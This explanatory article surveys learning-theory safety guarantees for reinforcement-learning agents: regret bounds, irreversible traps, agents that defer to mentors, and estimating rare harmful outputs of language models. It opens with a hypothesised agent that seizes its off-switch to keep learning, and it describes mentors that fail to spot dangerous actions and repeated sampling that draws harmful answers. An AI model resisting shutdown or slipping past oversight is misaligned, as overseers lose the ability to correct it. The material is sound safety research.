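Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this work is worth pursuing but doubts it covers the systems that matter most. In the theory, an agent learns by adjusting the weights on a list of hypotheses. Byrnes argues that a system able to invent new concepts as people do must also learn which thoughts are worth having, as a player learns which moves win a video game. Such a system would pursue goals while learning, and might find that taking control of its off-switch helped it keep learning. He expects that either nobody will be able to prove regret bounds for such systems or any proof will have to deal explicitly with the ways their goals can go wrong.

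Byrnes is especially suspicious of the argument that a low regret bound proves an agent won't seize its off-switch if doing so would score badly. He can't point to a flaw in this argument but finds it too easy. Its strength depends largely on how small the bound is. A normalised regret of 0.006, the figure for the slot machines at γ = 0.9999, is compatible with a 0.6% chance of losing everything. Learnability alone doesn't bound the regret at any particular γ.

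In reply to doubts about whether the theory applies to real systems, Kosoy has argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. She believes this holds for algorithms that use deep neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or the rate. Until someone does, an owner can't use the claim to predict how an agent with a given γ will behave in a given world.

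## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The class of all computable worlds is not learnable, as an example with two buttons shows. In one world, pressing button A fixes the reward at 1 for every later step, and pressing button B fixes it at 0. In the other world, the buttons do the opposite. The agent has to press one, can't tell the worlds apart beforehand, and can't change the result afterwards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a pair of worlds like this to show that AIXI satisfies no regret bound over all computable worlds.

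If a policy presses A with probability p, its expected regret over the next T steps is (1−p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in at least one world. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both, which is the lowest possible worst case. The worst-case normalised regret is at least 1/2 at every discount factor, so a longer horizon doesn't help.

Now suppose the agent may also leave both buttons alone and collect 0.9 a step. If it does that forever, it earns 0.1 a step less than the best policy for whichever world it is in, and no policy does better in the worst case. An owner who can run the agent only once might want this policy. But its regret grows in proportion to time, so it fails the standard of learnability.

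A trap does less harm if the agent can find out where it is without stepping into it. Suppose one of two buttons is a trap, and a light points to the good one 60% of the time, independently at each step. After 350 looks, the probability that the light has pointed to the trap more often than to the good button is below 0.1%. At γ = 0.9999, waiting that long loses about 3.4% of the value, and at larger γ the agent can look for longer and lose less. The two possible worlds, one for each position of the trap, are therefore learnable even though both contain a trap. Kosoy has sketched an agent that starts with actions it knows to be safe, learns from them which other actions are safe, and widens the set in stages. In general, though, even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

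### How an agent in a trap can count as optimal

If the agent presses A in the second world, every policy earns 0 from then on. The agent therefore has no shortfall from the best available value, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal. Under a PAC-MDP guarantee, only the press itself counts as a bad step. But after a million steps, the agent's regret is a million.

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this when they defined asymptotic optimality. An agent that enters a "hell" state it can't leave counts as optimal under both the strong and the weak versions of their definition. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps, and noted that PAC algorithms for Markov decision processes have the same problem.

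Some algorithms with good guarantees even lead agents into traps. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 0.9, and there is also a button the agent has never pressed. R-MAX assigns the button the highest value any policy could earn, so the agent will press it however high the lever's reward is. If the button is a trap, the agent cannot recover after pressing it once.

Regret measured from the start includes the loss from a trap, so a theorem can bound it only in worlds without traps. Steven Byrnes explains why in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. An agent has to try everything many times to avoid permanently missing a great opportunity, and if one of those things is a trap, the agent learns this only by falling into it. Byrnes quotes Kosoy's definition of a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time.

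Analyses usually assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues call this ergodicity, a word others often reserve for the stronger condition that every policy keeps visiting every state. UCRL2's diameter is finite only if the MDP is communicating. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent can approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour efficiently in small communicating MDPs, but without the assumption the task is NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

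### External regret and policy regret

External regret, a common definition of regret, doesn't count the loss from a trap. It compares the agent's total reward with what the best single action would have earned against the payoffs the agent actually faced. After the agent presses the wrong button, every action pays 0 in every round, so the best single action would also have earned nothing, and the external regret is zero.

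In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a stricter measure, policy regret. It compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned by playing the best single action at every step, with the environment reacting to those plays. If the agent presses the wrong button, its policy regret over T steps is T.

The two measures can also differ in worlds without traps. Consider a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect every round. A player earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects has no external regret, because cooperating would have earned less against the same opponent moves. But always cooperating would have earned 0.6 a round instead of about 0.2, so the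 agent's policy regret is about 0.4 a round.

Arora et al. proved that no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than time against an opponent with unlimited memory. As with the two buttons, the first move can do permanent damage, because for any first move that the algorithm makes with positive probability, there is an opponent who punishes that move forever.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the agent can play each action for a block of τ rounds and treat the block as one round. Only the first m rounds of each block still depend on the previous choice. If the ordinary regret over n rounds is at most √n, the policy regret over T rounds is then roughly at most

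√(τT) + mT/τ.

In a run of a million rounds with m = 1, the best block length is about 160, and the bound is about 19,000, compared with 1,000 for external regret. With m = 1,000, the bound rises to about 189,000. Once m passes about 150,000, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and is vacuous. A trap corresponds to an m as long as the whole run, so the bound is vacuous there too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that traps are especially hard to exclude when other agents are present, because other agents remember what happened.

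### Worlds where the agent can recover

An asymptotic guarantee can hold even if the agent has permanently damaged its own position. Under the recoverability condition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's position eventually becomes nearly as good as any other it could have reached. If the agent also eventually does nearly as well as possible from there, as Thompson sampling does, its regret grows more slowly than time.

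The two-button worlds fail the condition completely, because one press leaves a value of 1 available forever and the other leaves 0. The workshop also fails it when γ is constant, although any mistake there takes only one step to repair. At γ = 0.99, a worn machine lowers the value by about 0.009 compared with a sound one, however long the agent runs. The gap goes to zero only if the agent's horizon keeps growing.

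### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that in a dangerous world, meeting the limit guarantee itself leads an agent to disaster. In their theorem, an event is anything that is either true or false of the agent's entire history, such as "the rewards are 0 from some step on". An event is accessible infinitely often if a program can recognise some situation that keeps recurring, and a fixed plan of k steps from that situation would bring about the event with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

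The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in such a world, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Since the agent's destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

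Adding a red lever to the workshop shows how the proof works. Each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the machine for good, and otherwise does nothing. The best possible value is about 0.91, so No Heaven holds.

Suppose the agent pulls the red lever n−1 times and then never again. Consider a second world that behaves identically until the nth pull, after which it gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The agent never makes that pull, so its history is the same in both worlds. In the second world, one more pull would always secure a value of 1, but the agent's value stays at or below 0.91. Because this gap never closes, the agent isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore make the nth pull, whatever n is. It has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls, a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000, and zero chance of surviving for ever.

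The argument extends, one action at a time, to plans of any length. Suppose the agent can wreck the machine only by removing a guard and then pulling the lever. By the argument for single actions, it removes the guard infinitely often. Each time, it is one action from completing the plan, and in some computable world completing the plan once more brings a reward of 1 forever. So it must complete the plan infinitely often too.

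Weakly optimal agents are slightly better off, because in their case the theorem covers only events whose opportunities take up a positive share of the time. But Thompson sampling, Inq and a related agent called BayesExp try everything even in worlds where the No Heaven assumption fails.

Cohen and colleagues also ran these three agents in simulation, on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. An agent that crosses four unknown cells has about a 41% chance of avoiding every trap. In results averaged over 20 runs, all three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor did better than all of them.

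### How much the theorem proves

The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, since it also applies to an agent that acts cautiously for a trillion steps before it starts running Inq. An owner who plans to retire the agent after a year therefore learns little from the theorem about the risk during that year.

The word "incapacitated" can also be misleading. If the owner of the workshop removes the red lever, destruction may become inaccessible, but the agent still does its job. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They have in mind more powerful agents, which would have to lose many other abilities to be unable to destroy themselves, just as a psychiatric hospital may have to take away a patient's pens.

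A more basic objection is that the proof relies on absurd worlds. Nobody has reason to think that a lever that wrecks machines will bring permanent bliss on the thousandth pull, and a person can do very well without checking. Cohen has replied that people are only fairly sure of such things, and that under more realistic uncertainty an agent must either give up some knowledge or risk destroying itself.

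Both points seem right, but they apply to different kinds of risk. The agent has to keep pulling the lever forever because its class of worlds includes the absurd ones. With a more modest class, a finite number of tries may be enough, and an R-MAX agent that tries each action 100 times has only a 9.5% chance of wrecking the machine with the red lever. But a single jump off a cliff is fatal, and even a modest class can easily include a world where jumping is a good idea, so only prior knowledge about cliffs can justify never trying it.

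People use prior knowledge of this kind when they explore. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know how much they will enjoy it, but is confident that it won't poison them. This kind of exploration is useful, but it isn't asymptotically optimal because it leaves some possibilities untested for ever. AIXI may also stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. One response to the theorem is to give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality and rely on a good prior instead.

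### What counts as a trap

Whether a mistake is a trap depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty between the agent's ignorance of the world and chance within it. Suppose that after the agent presses one of the two buttons, a fair coin inside the world decides which was the good one. There is then only one possible world, and even an agent that knows it completely has a 50% chance of ruin, so every policy has zero regret. An agent that presses at random has the same odds as before, but there is no longer a trap, because regret measures only the loss due to ignorance. Similarly, if every policy ends in the same dead state, as the heat death of the universe might be, then reaching it isn't a mistake. Kosoy uses this argument to answer the worry that assuming no traps would contradict the second law of thermodynamics.

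The discount factor also affects how much of the total value a mistake removes. Suppose the agent normally earns a reward of 1 per step. One mistake stops all reward for 1,000 steps, after which the reward returns to normal. Another has no effect for 10,000 steps and then stops all reward permanently. The table gives the share of the total value lost to each mistake.

| γ | Reward stops for 1,000 steps | Ruin after 10,000 steps |
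|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | more than 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 10% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 1% | 90% |

At γ = 0.99, the temporary stoppage is as bad as a trap, and the agent would accept permanent ruin later for a tiny immediate gain. At γ = 0.99999, the stoppage is much less bad than a trap, and the agent would refuse that trade. Kosoy calls harmful but reversible mistakes quasi-traps, and notes that many regret bounds depend on the worst of them through quantities such as the diameter. But ruin beyond the agent's horizon hardly affects its normalised regret, even if the owner cares about it.

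### Can we assume the world has no traps?

Humanity has survived despite learning without resets. In 2018 Kosoy suggested that this is mainly because the world is favourable, in that one person or a small group can't easily lead all of humanity into a trap, and many people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then be roughly like learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. Kosoy remarked that this explanation is not a reason for optimism about surviving advanced AI. On this account, the world is reversible mainly for agents too weak to do much damage, and in the same discussion Kosoy said the assumption holds only as long as nobody applies too much optimization power.

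A critic in that discussion thought that people avoid traps largely by thinking ahead. Nobody learned to avoid nuclear war by trial and error, and preventing one takes continual effort. Governments also restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, on the basis of scientific knowledge that no one could have gathered alone in a lifetime. The critic described an agent that thinks there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war would be beneficial, because it would destroy other dangerous technology. If the agent used Thompson sampling, it would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis. Over 20 draws, if its beliefs didn't change, the chance that it would start a war at least once would be 64%.

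Kosoy replied that CFCs are weak evidence against the idea, because no small group could have used them to destroy humanity, and countries acted only after some damage was apparent. Kosoy wanted to describe worlds in which an agent can learn enough about each danger before reaching it. A designer might do this by discarding some hypotheses in advance, starting with unlikely ones such as that nuclear war is beneficial, but Kosoy had only sketched how. The critic didn't object to studying such worlds but didn't expect ours to be one, and so didn't think an algorithm that needs this assumption would be safe to run.

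On a small scale, parents similarly try to keep a child in surroundings where almost any mistake can be undone, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a broken arm, which is acceptable, and a broken neck, which is not.

The assumption might also hold only approximately. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant proposed assuming that some baseline policy never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time needed to get back. The participant thought this would be roughly true because most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. An agent could then, in the participant's view, be guaranteed to be optimal to within the same approximation. Another participant replied that this is "usually impossible" in the real world.

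The accuracy of the approximation depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 a step until it is ruined, and at every step it takes a reasonable-looking action that has a one in a million chance of ruining it permanently. At γ = 0.9999, it loses about 1% of the achievable value, and a theorem that ignored traps would be nearly right. At γ = 0.999999, it loses half. As γ approaches 1, it loses almost everything, even though ordinary mistakes become negligible in the same limit.

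## Guarantees that hold during learning because the agent can ask for help

If an agent can't safely find out which of two buttons is a trap, it could ask someone who knows. Several guarantees apply to agents that can hand a decision to a trusted adviser, usually called a mentor. The strongest of these guarantees limit the damage an agent does while it is still learning.

### Why low average regret is not enough

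An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over many steps is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. To keep the total risk to 1% over a million steps, its average risk per step can be at most about 10^−8.

An agent whose regret grows slowly can still miss this target badly. UCB1 pulls the worse lever about 2,500 times in a million pulls, by the rough estimate for the 0.5 and 0.6 slot machines. If each of those 2,500 pulls also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all would be about 8%. Keeping the total risk to 1% would allow only ten such pulls.

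The stricter target is subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not just average regret per step, goes to zero as the run length T grows. The total risk an agent has taken can't fall during a run, but the designer chooses T beforehand, and an agent built for a longer run can be more careful from the start. The result is a family of agents, one for each T, like Kosoy's metapolicies.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

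*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new situation at each step, such as a patient's scan. The agent either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a disaster has happened.

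The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to situations it hasn't asked about. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that if the mentor took an action in one situation, taking the same action in another situation at distance r adds at most L × r to the risk, for some constant L.

Even so, no agent can always do well with few questions. Suppose L is 1, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Suppose also that the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that in each section one action has no risk and the other has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks only 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the risky action on about 45% of its steps, and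 its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues generalize this example, proving that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

The example requires a mentor whose behaviour can follow any pattern. The positive result assumes the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner of the class. If d is finite, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

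The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, much as Schurz's meta-inductivist does for forecasters. At randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within a distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

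### How the length of the run sets the agent's caution

The random questions limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm each time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turn this into a more general proof. For situations described by n numbers, they set the expected number of random questions k and the distance ε from T:

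k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

A learner that saw the mentor's choice at every step would make at most d mistakes. A learner that sees it on only a share k/T of the steps makes at most dT/k on average. Each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most

L × ε × d × T/k = L × d × T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The table shows the simplest case, where n, d and L are all 1.

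| Steps planned | Random questions | Distance ε | Wrong actions, at most | Total extra risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 10^8 | 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |
| 10^12 | 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The number of wrong actions grows with the length of the run, but the harm each can do shrinks faster.

The rate of asking for help and the bound on extra risk are both much worse when a situation takes more than one number to describe. With n = 10 numbers and a run of 10^8 steps, the agent asks on at least 43% of steps, and the bound on extra risk is also 43%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take a run of 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with a set of the mentor's past decisions could improve the bounds significantly.

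The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no second attempt. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar assumptions, even in MDPs with infinitely many states. It measures regret against a mentor who starts in the same place and acts separately, so a single irreversible mistake can lose the agent up to 1 unit of reward at each remaining step. The agent's regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on total extra risk. In the middle row of the table, this limit is about a million out of a possible 100 million.

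### Delegating to an advisor who is only sometimes right

In these results the agent learns to match its mentor, so it may never do better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that an agent can come close to the best possible policy with help from a mediocre advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with a probability above some fixed minimum. On the slot machines, where nothing is dangerous, an advisor that chooses by tossing a coin meets both conditions. Always delegating to this advisor would lose an average of 0.05 per pull compared with the 0.6 lever, but the agent learns to pull that lever itself.

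The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. Every so often, it samples one according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't be a trap, since the advisor never enters one. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. In the two-button example, the agent delegates once and learns which world it is in from the button the advisor presses.

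The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. This keeps it from delegating forever over unlikely hypotheses, but it might drop the true hypothesis and then enter a trap. If the N hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the chance of dropping the true one is at most ηN. The designer lowers η as the discount horizon grows, roughly in proportion to the horizon to the power −1/4, so the risk tends to zero but is still positive at any horizon.

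The resulting bound on normalised regret also shrinks like the horizon to the power −1/4, but it starts high. It is vacuous until the horizon reaches about 64 million steps if there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the advisor is right at least 10% of the time, non-fatal errors lose little reward, and the constant is 1.

Kosoy's earlier version of the theory allows the advisor to make fatal mistakes, provided they become extremely rare as the horizon t grows. In one example, one action is a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The advisor almost never enters the trap but only slightly prefers the action with reward 1. The agent delegates to the advisor for about t^(2/3) rounds, then always takes the action the advisor chose most often. At t = 1,000,000, that is about 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the horizon. The advisor's preference then only needs to be slightly over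 1%, which takes on the order of 10,000 observations to detect.

More generally, the agent acts alone only when it expects an action to lose less than a threshold that shrinks faster than 1/t, so the total risk it accepts over t rounds goes to zero as t grows. A single policy with a fixed chance p of entering a trap would have linear regret, at least about pt. Kosoy's result avoids linear regret only because it uses a different policy for each horizon, and each of those policies can still enter a trap.

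### Mentee

Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues proposed in response to their theorem about curiosity, works in any computable world, without assuming a finite set of states. The more it expects to learn about the world and its mentor's policy, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

The probability that Mentee defers goes to zero, as Inq's exploration probability does. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with a constant discount factor, Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the value of handing control to the mentor from the same point. Both guarantees hold only in the limit. Like asymptotic optimality, the second starts from wherever Mentee has ended up, so it still holds if Mentee has already fallen into a trap.

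Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the grid of hidden traps where the three asymptotically optimal agents kept exploring until they were caught. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor, since it could return to the reward dispensers the mentor had led it to. This was a small test with an ideal mentor. The theory guarantees only safe exploration, and they warn that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

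### What each agent does on its first step

The agents with mentors differ most at the start of a run:

- The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed always asks on its first step, because it has no earlier situation to compare with. Its risk on that step is exactly the mentor's. On later steps, a wrong action adds at most Lε.
- Kosoy's agent takes only an action that is safe under every hypothesis on its list, and otherwise delegates. Its first step can't lead into a trap if one of the hypotheses is true and the advisor meets the conditions.
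- Mentee has no such protection. Its formula caps the chance of deferring on the first step at 79%, however much it could learn. If the two button worlds are equally likely and it has to press one, it presses the wrong button at least 10% of the time, even with a mentor who knows the right one.

Some agents have nobody to ask for help, because a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent can either follow an existing policy or do nothing for a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but could lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar situations. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, there is an environment in which every agent that always follows the policy on the first step has infinite expected regret.

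Their cautious agent acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and its regret grows more slowly than time if the situations come from a fixed source. The trusted region is larger for longer runs, which allows a larger loss on the first step. With a mentor, a longer run allows a smaller loss on that step, because ε shrinks as T grows. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no agent in this setting can guarantee, without help, that its regret grows more slowly than time.

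### How good the mentor has to be

All the guarantees that involve a mentor depend on the mentor's competence. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent that matches this mentor has no better odds. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

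Experiments with imperfect helpers support this concern. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated robots with a separate recovery controller that can step in to prevent falls. Good controllers cut falls during training by factors of 2 to 21 compared with PPO. For one walking robot, controllers below a certain standard led to about three times as many falls as PPO without help, and the robot failed to learn its task. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested Thompson sampling agents that learned from an expert's choices. An expert who chose at random among the wrong actions neither helped nor harmed the agent. An expert whose choices suited a different world could make regret higher than if the agent had learned nothing from the expert, because the agent came to believe it was in that world.

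A mentor may also fail to recognise danger in what the agent does. In the results above, the mentor only shows what they would do, and the agent decides when to ask. The mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise such actions in time, but they doubt that is possible in complex worlds. A person might never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated or unfamiliar, and for the same reason might not recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

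The mentor also has to know what to do in situations the agent creates. Kosoy's advisor must avoid traps in every state, including states the advisor would never have reached alone. A pilot who has always flown carefully may have little idea how to recover from a spin that an agent got the plane into.

Finally, the agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will apply the wrong advice. Plaut and colleagues' proof requires exact distances between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. If a detector missed one unfamiliar situation in 1,000, an agent that met 10,000 of them would act without help in about ten, and the theorem would put no limit on the harm.

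### Imitating a trusted person instead of asking

Asking a person for help takes their time, so developers often train a model to predict what a trusted person would do and penalise the agent for straying far from its predictions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may give much less protection than it seems to. A careful predictor has little evidence about what the person would do in a new kind of situation, so it can't rule out actions that the person would never take. The penalty therefore does little to restrict a capable agent in such situations, where restrictions matter most.

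They prove this for an ideal Bayesian predictor, and show that more data from the trusted person reduces the problem only extremely slowly. In their experiment, a language model behaved badly but not catastrophically, and they say the systems they studied were too weak to show the full failure. They propose a predictor that asks the person for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version needs too much computation to run, and in 2025 they had no way to test an approximation.

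## Online guarantees and models that stop learning before deployment

An agent that asks a mentor for help keeps learning for as long as it acts, and so does UCB1. Developers of most AI products instead freeze the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release, so using the model doesn't change them.

The learner in a regret theorem is a sequence of functions, not a single predictor or policy. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines it as one function for each step, each of which takes everything that happened earlier as its input. Freezing the learner replaces all the later functions with a copy of the current one.

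Like R-MAX, a slot-machine agent that freezes its choice after 130 pulls of each lever can settle permanently on the wrong one. This happens in about 5% of the slot-machine agent's runs, so a theorem that regret grows more slowly than time no longer applies to it.

### From regret to a frozen predictor

One guarantee still holds after the model is frozen, for prediction problems where examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Let h_t be the predictor the learner has built from the first t−1 examples. Let ℓ(h, z) be the loss of predictor h on example z, between 0 and 1, and let L(h) be the expected loss of h on a new example. Let h* be the predictor with the lowest L in the regret bound's comparison class.

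1. The learner built h_t without seeing example z_t, and z_t is independent of the examples it did see. So z_t is as good as a new example, and on average ℓ(h_t, z_t) equals L(h_t).
2. The choice of h* doesn't depend on the examples, so its expected total loss over T examples is T × L(h*).
3. If the regret is at most R, the learner's total loss is at most R more than the total loss of h*.

Taking expectations and dividing by T gives

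(1/T) × Σ_{t=1…T} E[L(h_t)] ≤ L(h*) + R/T.

The left side is the expected loss of a predictor drawn at random from the T snapshots. So if a developer saves every snapshot, picks one at random and freezes it, the frozen predictor's expected excess loss is at most R/T. Researchers call this online-to-batch conversion. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, the average of all T snapshots meets the same bound.

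The bound for following the best of 100 forecasters limits the excess to 0.048 after 1,000 examples and 0.0048 after 100,000. It has no unspecified constants, so a developer can calculate both numbers before training starts.

The bound doesn't cover the last snapshot, which is the one a developer would naturally release. A learner could have good predictors for 999 steps and a useless one at step 1,000. The useless predictor adds at most 1 to the learner's regret, and a random draw picks it only once in 1,000 times, but a developer who always releases the last snapshot would release the useless predictor.

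### What happens when the data change

Independence matters in the first step. In *Prospective Learning* (2024), De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues describe a source in which the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. A learner that predicts 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong 20% of the time, while the best fixed prediction is wrong 50% of the time. The learner's regret per step is therefore −0.3, and the formula would imply that a frozen snapshot is wrong only 20% of the time. But a frozen snapshot always predicts the same label, so it is wrong half the time.

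A second problem is that data after release may come from a different source than the training data. Suppose that one case in ten after release is of a kind that never came up in training, and the rest are as before. The excess loss after 100,000 examples can then be as high as about 0.104. More training data of the old kind would shrink the 0.004 but not the 0.1. De Silva and colleagues describe the assumption that training and future data come independently from the same source as "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice".

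Continuing to update doesn't always solve this. Suppose the task is to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled "above" or "below". With 1,000 independent examples, a simple learner can reduce its expected error to about 1 in 1,000. But if an adversary always picks the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, and labels it by coin toss, every learner will be wrong half the time on average, however many examples it sees. Blanchard and Kpotufe study the cases in between, where the adversary must draw each example from a permitted set of distributions. If no distribution in the set can put too much probability on a small range, learning is possible. For linear classifiers, they show that one algorithm works for every permitted set on which any learner could succeed.

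Even when online learning works, it guarantees performance only on average. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that online training can reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, but that individual errors can still occur.

### Testing a policy that stays the same

Freezing also makes a policy testable. If a frozen policy fails independently with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1−p)^n, or about e^(−pn). At p = 3/n this is e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

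3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to reach the same conclusion.

This needs no environment class, prior or knowledge of how the developer trained the model, but the trials must be representative. If the situations in which a model fails are 100 times more common in use than in the test, 3 million trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000 in use. If those situations never occur in the test, the trials put no limit on the failure rate in use.

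A learning agent is much harder to test by repeated trials, because each update produces a new policy. The tester can restart the agent from scratch, but then each trial must simulate a complete deployment. Ruling out a 1% chance of disaster in a year of use would take about 300 simulated year-long deployments without one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Three million trials may not be enough to test a widely used model, because at a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from much smaller samples.

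One approach is to estimate the probability of failure instead of counting failures. For a given request, a model has some chance of producing a harmful answer, even if it refuses nearly every time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each request in a test set and found that the highest values grow in a regular way with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000, which is a chance of about 1.7%.

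In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assumed that requests during deployment come from the same source as the test requests, so the results don't show how well the method works when people's requests change.

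Another way to estimate a rare failure rate is to sample from a model that fails more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, which is 1,000 times as often as the original. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each counting for about 1/1,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would show no harmful answers about 95% of the time. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

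The same paper shows that testing each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when only its most likely response was counted. When each request was sampled 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

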